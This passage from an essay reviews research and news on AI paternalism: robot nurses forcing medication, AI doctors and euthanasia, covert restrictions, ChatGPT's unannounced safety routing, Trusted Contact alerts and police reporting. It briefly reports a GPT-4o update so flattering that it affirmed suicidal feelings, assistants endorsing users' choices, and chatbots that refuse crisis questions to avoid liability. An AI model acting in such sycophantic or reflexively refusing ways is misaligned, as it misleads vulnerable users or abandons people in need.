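*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2022) uses a short story set in 2035 about forced medication, an intervention far stronger than a nudge. A patient refuses medicine. The supervising doctor has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, because the patient might otherwise be in danger, but the nurse has reason to think it isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse, a human in some versions and an advanced robot in others, either medicates the patient by force or respects the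 refusal.

An anthropologist first read 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, the version of the scenario in which a robot nurse uses force on a patient. They most often reacted with aversion and fear, mainly because the patient had lost control. Many focused so much on this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When the anthropologist asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, some found that worse, because a human would know what she was doing to the patient. Others found it less frightening, because a human could explain herself or ask the doctor what the order meant.

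A few residents who needed the most care were less disturbed by the idea of robot nurses and "supposed they would get used to anything". A survey might count them as accepting the robots, but they sound resigned.

In the four experiments that followed, each person read one version and rated the nurse's decision from 1 to 7 on ten statements, such as that it was morally right or that it was inhumane. The abstract gives 2,150 participants, but the analysed samples add up to about 1,880. The table shows how much less people approved of force when a robot used it.

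| Where | People | What else the researchers varied | Robot's penalty for using force, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
| Online | 981 | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| Library in Helsinki | 267 | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| Online | 500 | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | About 0.7 on average |

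The last figure is half the 1.44 that Laakasuo and colleagues report, because theirs appears to be the sum of the gaps for the two doctors.

When the nurse respected the refusal, robots were not consistently rated lower than humans. The gap between robot and human ratings thus depended on the nurse's decision, and this dependence accounted for 2% to 6% of the variation in ratings, after setting aside what the other factors explained. The effect was modest but appeared in all four experiments. The published statistics also imply that using force lowered approval of the robot at least three times as much as it lowered approval of the human. A general dislike of coercion therefore can't explain the results, since people were much more forgiving when a human used force.

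The later experiments tested other explanations, including that people simply think robots are bad nurses. One experiment described the nurse either as precise and admired by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes, and the robot's penalty was about the same in both cases. People preferred a competent human nurse to follow her own judgment and an incompetent one to obey the doctor, but they showed no such switch for robots.

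People might also expect a robot to do more harm. In the Helsinki experiment, the robot's penalty remained whether the patient died of a sudden illness the next day or stayed the same. Readers judged every decision more harshly after a death, even though nothing in the story linked the death to the decision. Having a human in charge also made little difference to how people judged the robot. They were no harsher on a robot that used force when the order came from an AI doctor rather than a human one, and they especially approved of a robot nurse that disobeyed an AI doctor.

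This last result shows that the story is ambiguous, because a nurse who respects the patient's refusal also disobeys the doctor. Readers may have approved of respecting the patient, resisting a bad order, or both. The medicine also wasn't strictly necessary, and readers might have judged differently if the patient would have died without it. The researchers designed the first experiment in 2015, years before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

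### Insisting without force

A robot can also overrule someone with words. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the nursing story for 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese. Their patient lives at home, has no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. The nurse explains how the medicine affects her health, then either respects her decision or, without touching her, says "you will have to take the medication".

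People rated the nurse's behaviour 5.16 out of 7 for moral acceptability when the nurse respected the refusal and 4.54 when the nurse insisted. Whether the nurse was a human or a robot made no detectable difference. This suggests that people object to a robot using force, not to every robot that overrules a patient. But the stories differ in other ways. No human doctor gives an order in the second story, and its readers know that the patient's mind is clear. Soares and colleagues also recruited people through social networks and acquaintances, so their sample may be unusual.

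Even insisting scored above the midpoint of 4. People saw the nurse who insisted as colder but more competent and trustworthy. A company that measured only trust might therefore conclude that patients want a robot that insists, although people found insisting less acceptable.

Participants held the robot less responsible than the human, rating the robot's responsibility at 3.30 out of 7 and the human's at 4.44. In the Finnish care homes, two-thirds of residents blamed the doctor or the programmer for the forced medication. If people can't hold the robot to account, they have a reason to want a human to make the decision.

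### Robot doctors and the end of life

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. An "asymmetry effect" means that people judge the same decision differently when a machine makes it. In most of the stories, a doctor either turns off life support or keeps it on for a patient who has been in a coma for five years and will almost certainly never wake.

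English-speaking participants approved of turning it off 0.76 points more on a seven-point scale when the doctor was a human rather than a robot. For Czech participants, the gap was 0.52 points. Neither group distinguished between human and robot doctors who kept it on.

In two further experiments, one doctor recommended turning off life support and another decided to do it, and either could be a human or a machine. Approval was highest when both were human, so leaving the final decision to a human didn't make an AI's recommendation as acceptable as a human's. Averaged across human and robot deciders, approval was lower when an AI made the recommendation, by 0.57 points among Finnish speakers and 0.77 among English speakers. Companies often promise that a person will review their AI's recommendations, but this may only partly reassure people.

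When researchers described the robot doctor as highly competent, they no longer found a clear gap between it and a human for turning off life support, but people now preferred a human to make the decision to keep life support on. In another experiment, using a method that was easy to explain raised approval of the robot by only 0.21 points, about as much as making its predictions right 12% more often. However, the explanations described how a type of algorithm works, not why the robot reached its decision about a particular patient.

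One experiment involved a conscious patient who repeatedly asked to die. According to the abstract, people's preference for human over robot doctors disappeared for active euthanasia, including lethal injections. In the detailed results, it disappeared only when the doctor withdrew a respirator at the patient's request, and people still preferred a human to give a fatal dose of sedatives. Even the respirator result is weak evidence, because the preference for human doctors didn't vary reliably between the four kinds of treatment tested.

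Laakasuo and colleagues call the whole series exploratory, since none of their hypotheses held consistently. The stories also aren't clear cases of paternalism, because a patient in a coma can't refuse anything and the conscious patient gets what he asked for. But they show that a machine can lose approval without overruling anybody, so the robot nurse's penalty may not be entirely about the patient's autonomy. Perhaps people want drastic, hard-to-undo actions left to humans. That would explain the reactions to force and to turning off life support, and the lack of a penalty for a robot that only insists. It doesn't explain why withdrawing the respirator might be an exception.

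### Assistants that act by themselves

Many people already have AI assistants that can shop and send emails. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 people about 23 everyday scenarios that varied in how proactive an AI assistant was. Participants broadly accepted what Mihale-Wilson calls "soft paternalism", meaning mild steering rather than interference only with uninformed choices. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own.

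People who resisted the assistant's actions didn't always think those actions reduced their autonomy. They may have resisted for other reasons, such as fear that the assistant would buy the wrong thing. Designers could address that fear by making the assistant more accurate, without giving users any more control.

In the companion study *From Whether to How Much*, with 272 people and 23 scenarios, Mihale-Wilson (2025) found that people most often chose to delegate part of a task. OpenAI's example of an agent that prepares a refund request and waits for approval fits this preference. But partial delegation may not suit every task. Someone may be happy for an assistant to reorder washing powder without asking but want to approve every message to their doctor.

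### Why people may fail to object

Reactance makes people fight strict limits on their screen time. It can be childish, but it also protects them, because someone who resents a restriction will look for a way around it or complain to whoever imposed it.

None of this happens if they don't notice the restriction. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* describes an online experiment in which 137 people had to buy a T-shirt from a web shop while a budget app influenced what they could do. The researchers compared five levels of influence:

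- no influence by AI;
- a nudge;
- a restriction that could be reversed;
- a restriction that could not be reversed;
- a covert restriction.

Participants gave their reactions right after shopping and again after reading about AI-supported decisions and how such decisions can become paternalistic. The researchers concluded that people may struggle to activate their natural defences against highly paternalistic systems. They call this a "reactance deficit".

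The experiment had only about 27 people at each level, so it can't show much about differences between the levels. Calling the weak reaction a deficit also assumes that people had something to be upset about, but someone who doesn't care which T-shirt they get might reasonably not react. And reading about the dangers of paternalism could prompt people to complain when they didn't mind. But the mechanism is plausible, especially for covert restrictions, because people can't resent a limit they don't know about.

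If it is right, a lack of complaints is poor evidence of consent. Suppose 100 customers use an app that secretly hides every T-shirt above £20, and 40 of them would have preferred a more expensive one. Five of the 40 discover the filter and complain. The other 95 customers seem content to the company, but 35 of them missed a T-shirt they would have liked better and didn't know about the filter. It made no difference to the remaining 60, but they hadn't agreed to it either.

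A lack of complaints is usually some evidence of acceptance, because people who mind tend to protest. But people can't protest a restriction they don't know about, even if they would object to it. Complaints are therefore least informative about the systems that take the most control and hide it best, which are also the systems where consent matters most. Asking people again once they understand what the app did is a much better test, even if the explanation influences some of their answers.

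### What makes a use of AI acceptable

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tried to predict reactions to a much wider range of uses. Their 589 American participants each considered 12 uses from a list of 100. They ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural and whether it reduced accountability, then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. The table gives some of the results relevant to guidance and care.

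| Use of AI | Acceptability (4 is neutral) | Called it risky | Saw a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to live and which home to buy | 4.36 | 60% | 51% |
| Emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 62% |
| Tracking all your actions to give you better help | 4.00 | 61% | 56% |
| Making decisions about your medical treatment | 3.73 | 77% | 35% |
| Choosing your career and other major life decisions | 3.29 | 74% | 26% |
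| Medical advice with no health professional involved | 2.98 | 88% | 23% |
| A robot that cares for an elderly parent | 2.82 | 68% | 43% |

People found it less acceptable to rely on AI for medical advice without a professional than to let AI make treatment decisions. Advice normally takes less control from a patient than a decision does, so people must have cared about more than the degree of control. The absence of a human probably mattered too, as it did in the stories about nurses and doctors.

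For personal uses, the researchers' formula for average acceptability is

3.90 + 2.72 × benefit − 1.04 × risk − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability,

where each quality is the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. For emotional support, 62% saw a benefit, 37% a risk, 4% dishonesty, 58% something unnatural and 20% reduced accountability. The formula gives 4.21, very close to the actual 4.25.

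Across all 100 uses, the five qualities predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability. This figure probably overstates the theory's accuracy, because the same people supplied both sets of answers, and someone who disliked a use might tick the bad qualities to match. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the views of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the qualities still predicted 47%. Benefit and risk clearly matter, but so does honesty. That fits Sunstein's finding about subliminal messages and suggests that people who discovered a hidden filter might object even if it had saved them money.

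Participants with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, though the correlation was modest (0.22). Experience may reassure people, or people who already approve of AI may use it more. Most of the personal uses on the list are things people would choose for themselves, so the ratings are better evidence about requested help than about paternalism.

### Liking advice and following it

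*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared what people thought of advice with what they did after getting it. About a quarter of the 572 participants served as advisers. The others decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing the researchers would carry out the winner's decision with real money. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser and some with nobody.

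People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by nearly a full standard deviation on each measure. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and these differences were not statistically significant. The evidence that advice has no effect is only weak to moderate, so a small effect remains possible.

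The AI may have been popular partly because it didn't pressure people. It endorsed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the humans' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, so it had apparently adapted to the person it was talking to.

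People also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. An AI that told people to give everything away might have changed more minds and earned worse ratings, so the result doesn't show that people would welcome a machine that tries hard to improve their choices. The decision was about helping others, whereas paternalism aims to change what people do for their own good.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and two to three weeks later 75.6% of these said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies. The personal conversations therefore raised the figure by about 16 percentage points. Much of the 75.6% may reflect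 small suggestions or a wish to give a cooperative answer.

People followed the advice slightly more often when the AI had their personal details (77.7% compared with 73.6%). But those who discussed their problems ended up with no better well-being than those who discussed hobbies. This counts against the argument that personal guidance will improve people's lives, although a single conversation with an older model is a limited test. It also shows that we can't judge whether advice was good by whether people followed it.

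People seem to be somewhat selective about which AI advice they accept. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

### Reactions by type of intervention

People trust an AI's advice more than a person's, but they would rather have a human nurse than a machine force medicine on a patient. The difference may depend on what the machine does, since it only gives advice in the first case but overrules the patient in the second.

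| What the machine does | Reaction | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | People like it and often say they follow it | Real decisions changed little or not measurably |
| Steers mildly | Broad acceptance | People judged imagined assistants |
| Insists after a refusal | Less approval than for respecting the refusal, whether robot or human | One story and an unrepresentative sample |
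| Restricts options | Weaker resistance than the loss of control would suggest | One small experiment about a T-shirt |
| Acts entirely on its own | Consistent resistance | People judged imagined assistants |
| Uses physical force | Disapproval, much stronger for a robot | Versions of a single story |

People lose little by letting a machine advise them, because they can ignore bad advice. They have no such choice when a machine uses force, and several care home residents worried that they couldn't reason with a robot that did. Between these extremes, people mostly become less accepting as the machine takes more control. Restriction doesn't fit this pattern, most likely because people react to the control they notice. A designer could therefore make an intervention more acceptable either by giving the machine less control or by hiding how much it has, and approval ratings would look similar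 in both cases.

The table has no row for alerting relatives, doctors or the police, because none of these findings isolates that step. Support for mild steering doesn't show that people would accept such alerts, since someone might welcome a reminder about wine from their watch but be furious if the same watch alerted their sister.

### How far imagined scenarios predict conduct

In the nursing and end-of-life experiments, people judged scenarios set in 2035 or 2051 that involved somebody else. Someone who condemns a robot for overruling a stranger might still want it to overrule their own confused father, or the other way round. The care home residents were closer to the patient's situation, and the most dependent of them reacted least. People may therefore relax their principles about robots once they need one, though it would be hard to tell whether they had changed their minds or become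 resigned.

Scenarios are better for ranking interventions than for predicting how many people will respond in a given way. People objected more to force from a robot than from a human in two countries, both online and in person, so it is reasonable to expect the same of real patients. But a hospital can't use a score of 4.54 out of 7 for insisting to predict how many patients would take the medicine, argue or send the robot away. The donation experiment also suggests that ratings may not predict behaviour, because people rated their advisers very differently but showed no clear difference in how they used their money.

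Experiments in which people's choices cost them money would give better evidence. Researchers could give volunteers £50 to spend in a real shop, put a budget filter on some of their accounts, and tell only half of those affected about it. They could then explain the filter to everyone who had it and let each person pay to remove it or keep it for free. The share who paid, and how much they paid, would show how strongly people objected once they understood the filter. Those who hadn't known about it could also say whether they would have accepted it at the start. Records of how adults have responded to real chatbots that intervene are messier than such an experiment would be, but they involve much higher stakes than shopping.

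## How adults have responded to chatbots that intervene for their good

Participants in the nursing experiments knew that no robot would ever force medicine on them, but ChatGPT's users experienced a real intervention in September 2025, when OpenAI began sending some of their messages to a different model based on their content. OpenAI has since let adults name someone it may alert if they seem to be in danger, and a mass shooting in Canada has raised the question of when it should tell the police about a user. The reactions are messier evidence than experimental results, but they come from people who were using the product.

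### A change of model in mid-conversation

After users complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the new system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He wrote that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which would handle the topic "with extra care". The system decided separately for each message, so a switch was temporary.

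The Decoder reports that OpenAI had first presented this kind of switching as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", but Turley's wording covered far more. One user's technical review found that the system often sent harmless emotional or personal messages, as well as questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness, to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Other users got similar results, though nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many conversations were affected.

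The wider trigger makes the switch harder to justify. Someone in acute distress may not be choosing freely, so a soft paternalist could accept a brief intervention. But someone writing about a dead parent, or asking a chatbot whether it is conscious, is usually capable of choosing which model to talk to. Replacing that model for their own good is a mild form of hard paternalism, because they can still ignore the reply.

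Users got no notice when the model changed. Turley pointed out that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but people who don't know about the switching have no reason to ask.

### What the complaints were about

Many of the angriest users were paying subscribers. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who wanted adults to choose a model that suited their "risk tolerance" and complained of "silent overrides". Users could not turn the system off. Nield compares the feeling to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house.

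That subscriber objected to both the protection and the secrecy. Others mainly missed GPT-4o, which some users regarded as a friend or romantic partner. OpenAI had earlier replaced it with GPT-5, which they found cold. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, reports that almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the old model and that OpenAI brought it back. Members of the movement to keep it then worried that the company was sending them to GPT-5 anyway, "without consent or notification".

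These grievances call for different remedies, as the table shows.

| Possible change | Anger at secrecy | Anger at losing a favoured model | Anger at being protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT announces every switch | Resolved | Remains | Remains |
| The favoured model stays, but OpenAI quietly makes it more cautious | Remains | Partly resolved | Remains |
| Adults can turn switching off | Mostly resolved | Resolved | Resolved |

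People signed the petition because OpenAI had taken away a model they liked, and many would presumably have signed even if OpenAI had done so to save money. The signatures therefore shouldn't be counted as opposition to protection.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o also worried OpenAI's critics. According to The Decoder, an update in spring 2025 made the model so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and people who saw the chatbot as a real friend seemed especially vulnerable. OpenAI withdrew the update. Some of the users who most resented the switching may have been among those who most needed it, but this can't be assumed of any particular user. A company that treated every complaint as a symptom of attachment would never learn from complaints that it had made a mistake.

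Turley compared the system to ChatGPT's existing practice of passing difficult questions to models that reason for longer. The comparison is only partly convincing. People probably don't care which model does their tax calculation as long as the answer is right, but someone describing a break-up may care a great deal about tone, so a more careful reply could be worse for their purposes.

OpenAI could have made a better argument. A company that knows one of its models handles suicidal messages badly has good reason to stop that model from answering them, even if the user prefers it. This justifies switching the user to another model, but not doing so without telling them. A short notice would be easy to add, although some people in distress might take it as a rejection.

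The dispute is much better evidence of why people object than of how many do. Users who never noticed a switch couldn't complain about it, and those who got a better answer had little reason to post on Reddit. The T-shirt experiment raised the same problem, but this dispute involved a real product and higher stakes.

### OpenAI's stated policy on paternalism

Seven months earlier, OpenAI had promised to avoid this kind of treatment. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, ranked instructions by how easily people could change them (OpenAI, 2025). They ranged from strict rules that nobody outside the company could lift to weaker ones, called guidelines, that a hint could override. For example, asking the chatbot to talk like a realistic pirate lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI wanted as many instructions as possible to be guidelines,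 to "maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". Nolan reports that the company described its looser rules on sexual and violent content as a move away from "AI paternalism".

The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was one of the rules that users could not lift. In conversations about mental health, the model was supposed to help people feel heard, offer crisis numbers where appropriate and never "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI's examples of bad replies include one that changes the subject and one that simply tells a suicidal person to find a therapist. The model could advise a user about a difficult peer, but it could "in no circumstances" message the peer on its own initiative.

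All these rules apply to the model. OpenAI listed monitoring separately, among its safety protocols. A model could therefore follow the whole Spec while another system decided which model would answer and staff read messages that a detector had flagged. Users experience all this as one service, so someone who read the Spec would have learned only part of how ChatGPT would treat them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it wanted AI that more people could "access, understand, and help shape". Unannounced switching fails that standard, though OpenAI published that standard six months after the dispute.

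In October 2025, OpenAI moved back towards giving adults more freedom. *ChatGPT will now let users make erotica* (The Independent, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for users, and he thought OpenAI had now dealt with the serious problems well enough to relax the restrictions. Verified adults would be able to generate erotica. When critics attacked the plan, Altman defended it defiantly (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

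According to Nolan, OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages, and anyone it wasn't sure about would get the version for under-18s until they proved they were adults. Adults who wanted less protection would have to give the company more information about themselves, some of them only because the system had misjudged their age.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which the company organized around five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also wants its models to use good judgment in situations that their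 instructions don't cover. These two aims can conflict, because giving a model more discretion also gives it more room to overrule people.

OpenAI's new Model Spec addresses this conflict in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may consider whether she would regret it and raise that possibility with her, but it must not treat its prediction as a decision she has already made.

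This rule is close to Sunstein's idea of asking what an informed and unbiased person would choose, except that the model can use its answer only to start a conversation. It would also deal sensibly with the wine drinker. The model could tell her in the evening that she had regretted the third glass on other mornings, and she could still pour it.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarizes the policy as warning people that they are being idiots but letting them be idiots. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give the model little help with difficult cases. The email is an easy case because it can wait and its writer can answer a question about it, so it gives little guidance on someone who may die overnight. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

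### Naming someone to alert

For adults at risk of suicide, OpenAI's main answer is a feature they have to turn on. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 7 May, describes how it works:

1. A user over 18 opens ChatGPT's settings and names one other adult, such as a friend, relative or carer.
2. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can name someone else.
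3. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. When they detect it, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a brief email, text message or app notification. It explains that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in, but includes no details or transcript of the chat.

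The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. OpenAI developed the idea from the alerts it already offered to parents of teenagers.

This design meets most of the conditions of the middle position. The user opts in, chooses who will be alerted, and gets a warning that an alert may go out. The warning also lets someone who was writing a crime novel explain that to their chosen contact before the contact gets a frightening message.

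OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement whether a user who objects after the warning can remove the contact and stop an alert that reviewers are already considering. If so, the feature is like the YouTube app whose users could switch back whenever they liked, and someone determined to die could cancel the alert. If not, the user is bound by their earlier choice for about an hour, as in a Ulysses contract. Either rule is defensible, but people should know when they enrol which one applies.

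Because the alert leaves out the transcript, the sister doesn't learn what her brother wrote about her, which makes it easier for him to enrol. But she also can't tell whether he described a plan or a passing thought, so she has to ask him. In many families that would be the best thing she could do, and she knows him far better than a reviewer does. OpenAI warns that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing.

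The announcement came out on the day the feature launched, so it contains no figures on uptake. Even a large number of enrolments would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of those users were at risk. Suppose 1,000 users will write about suicide next month, 100 of them have named a contact and 80 of those contacts have accepted. Even a perfect detector could alert someone about only 80 of the 1,000. Many people confide in chatbots because they don't want to worry anybody, and asking someone to be their contact is likely to worry that person.

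### What people at risk want a chatbot to do

Varadarajan and colleagues asked people with mental health problems how a chatbot should respond to someone who is suicidal. They first collected more than 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities. They used software to find 2,008 posts that mentioned both AI and serious distress, then closely read 230 posts to design their survey.

Of the 202 people who took the survey, about half (51.5%) had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves in the past year. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both.

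Participants imagined telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. They then ranked six possible replies. The most popular was to acknowledge what they had written and then show standard crisis resources. Participants were divided over being connected to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

To compare groups, the researchers sorted the replies into three that offered resources or handed the person over to a human, and three that continued the conversation or adapted to the person. They subtracted the average rank of the resource and handover replies from the average rank of the others. Since 1 is the best rank, a positive score means people preferred resources and handover. Scores can range from −3 to +3. The average ranks in the table can be calculated from the scores, because the ranks from 1 to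 6 always average 3.5.

| Participants | Score | Average rank of resources and handover | Average rank of continuing the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 | 2.85 | 4.15 |
| Some suicidal thoughts | +0.54 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| At least two signs of high risk | +0.07 | About 3.5 | About 3.5 |

Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that the people for whom escalation may be most appropriate are the least inclined to want it. However, those at highest risk were almost evenly divided between resources and handover on one side and continued conversation on the other. The score also combines showing a phone number with bringing in another person, so it is unclear which of the two became less popular. And people were ranking replies to an imagined message, which may not predict what they would want, or what would help them, in a real crisis.

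The survey doesn't show what explains this pattern, but several explanations are plausible. People who have been suicidal may have seen the same hotline number many times, or may know from experience what can happen after an honest answer. People who have never been suicidal may be imagining someone else in danger, for whom calling in help seems obviously right.

A hard paternalist might answer that suicidal people's condition distorts their preferences, so those preferences shouldn't decide the matter. That is a reasonable reply to someone refusing help during a crisis, but it is weaker here because many participants were answering about a future crisis, much as people with bipolar disorder do when they write a self-binding directive. Still, some may have been very unwell when they answered, since 43.1% had been seriously distressed in the past month.

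Participants also did not want chatbots to ignore danger. They rated detecting a crisis 4.16 out of 5 for importance, and respectful disagreement slightly higher. They had reason to want both, since 54% had experienced an AI encouraging or normalizing something harmful, discouraging them from talking to others, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. Among the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year, the figure was 90.5%. Leaving people alone with a chatbot therefore carries risks too.

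About as many people would put human connection last as would put it first, so any single default is hard to defend. Asking users in advance would respect this difference. Trusted Contact partly does this by letting people choose whether a friend hears about a crisis, but someone who would rather talk to a trained stranger needs another option.

### Helping people without handing them off

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that some chatbots respond to crises in ways that mainly protect their makers from lawsuits. These chatbots readily explain how to feel less sad, but when a question is more alarming, they refuse to answer and give a hotline number. The researchers think this abandons people at the worst possible moment. A teenager describing their distress for the first time might take a standard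 referral as a rejection and not try again. Other people can't afford the services they are referred to, or have had bad experiences with them.

The proposed alternative is modelled on programmes that train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to support people in a crisis. The chatbot would ask directly about the danger, respond in proportion to it and keep talking before and during any referral. It might help someone write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line. It would also be open about its limits and about privacy.

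Kaveladze and colleagues would have the chatbot recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user pushes back, and they want stricter safeguards for younger children. But recommending care to an adult who refuses it is still advice, and they don't settle when, if ever, a company should go further and contact someone without the person's agreement.

The evidence for this approach is limited. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis and interviews with 16 experts. People had turned to AI because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening others. The experts considered human connection essential. The researchers concluded that a chatbot should make people more ready to take a helpful step, such as contacting someone, while calming any urge to do harm.

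About 70% of the 53 participants were 35 or younger, and all had responded to an appeal from the charity Mental Health America. People whom a chatbot had failed most badly may not have been able to take part. All ten researchers also contributed to the later paper arguing for empowerment, so the two papers aren't independent. Several worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and the later paper suggests protecting developers from liability if they follow design guidelines. Two of its other contributors work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention. These concerns don't refute the argument, but they are a reason to want a trial by other researchers.

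Some separate support comes from Varadarajan and colleagues, who found that participants whose chatbots more often suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. The odds were about twice as high for each step up the frequency scale. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional, although 89.1% of participants had received them. These are only correlations, and people with supportive friends may have prompted the chatbot to mention them. But they are a reason to test whether helping someone write to a friend works better than repeating a hotline number.

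OpenAI's policy already partly resembled this proposal. In the February 2025 Spec's example of a user asking about suicide methods, the assistant refuses to give the information and provides crisis numbers, but ends by offering to listen.

### Telling the police about a threat to others

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. In a letter to the Canadian government, O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered whether to tell the police. The reviewers decided against it because they didn't find "credible and imminent planning". After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account.

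By the time of the letter, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the date to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the same account today, it would report it. OpenAI also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact.

Reporting a planned shooting is meant to protect other people, so it isn't paternalism, and Mill's principle clearly allows it. Consent also can't play the role it plays in Trusted Contact, because nobody planning a murder would name a person for OpenAI to warn.

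El Shennawy's *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected* (2026) describes a survey of subscribers to The Logic, a Canadian business and technology publication. Among respondents, 77% supported requiring chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence, 10% opposed it and 13% were unsure. Yet fewer than 1% "greatly" trusted big technology and social media companies to protect their personal information. The rest trusted them somewhat or not at all.

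Because the respondents were subscribers to a business publication who chose to answer, about two months after a massacre, they don't represent Canadians as a whole. They were also thinking about other people's conversations, unlike the participants who ranked replies to their own suicidal thoughts, so the 77% can't be compared with the 21.8% who most wanted a human brought in. The survey does show that people who think the danger is serious enough can support monitoring without trusting whoever does it, and a company shouldn't take their support as confidence in how it handles their data.

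One reader supported reporting because it could at least identify "people in need of psychological intervention", which is a different goal from stopping a shooting. Used this way, a system that the public accepted to protect potential victims would also send police to people who were a danger only to themselves, or to nobody. Other readers worried about what companies would count as a threat and whether the authorities could handle the reports.

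The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes a lower threshold for reporting chatbot users to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he distinguishes rules about what a chatbot may tell people from rules that make a company monitor what people tell it. He argues that monitoring rules encourage corporate surveillance, and that innocent users could face police investigations if the threshold is too low. He also doubts that the duty to report would stay confined to chatbots, since technology companies handle emails, text messages and stored documents too.

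Geist accepts that companies need to escalate some cases, and that reporting this account would have been better in hindsight. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. Hindsight is especially misleading here because planned shootings are so rare that even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who were never going to hurt anyone. But a sound process can still have the wrong threshold, and OpenAI's decision to change its criteria suggests it came to believe its threshold was wrong.

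He would begin by making companies publish their rules for escalation and, once a year, the number of users they report to the authorities. If the rules seemed too strict, the government could set common standards. He points out that a Canadian minister had to summon OpenAI's executives to find out how the company decided when to escalate. Publishing the rules might help a few dangerous people avoid detection, so companies would have reason to keep some details of their detectors secret. They could still tell users which kinds of conversation a human reviewer may read and when that reviewer may call the police.

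## Monitoring that parents and families choose for someone else

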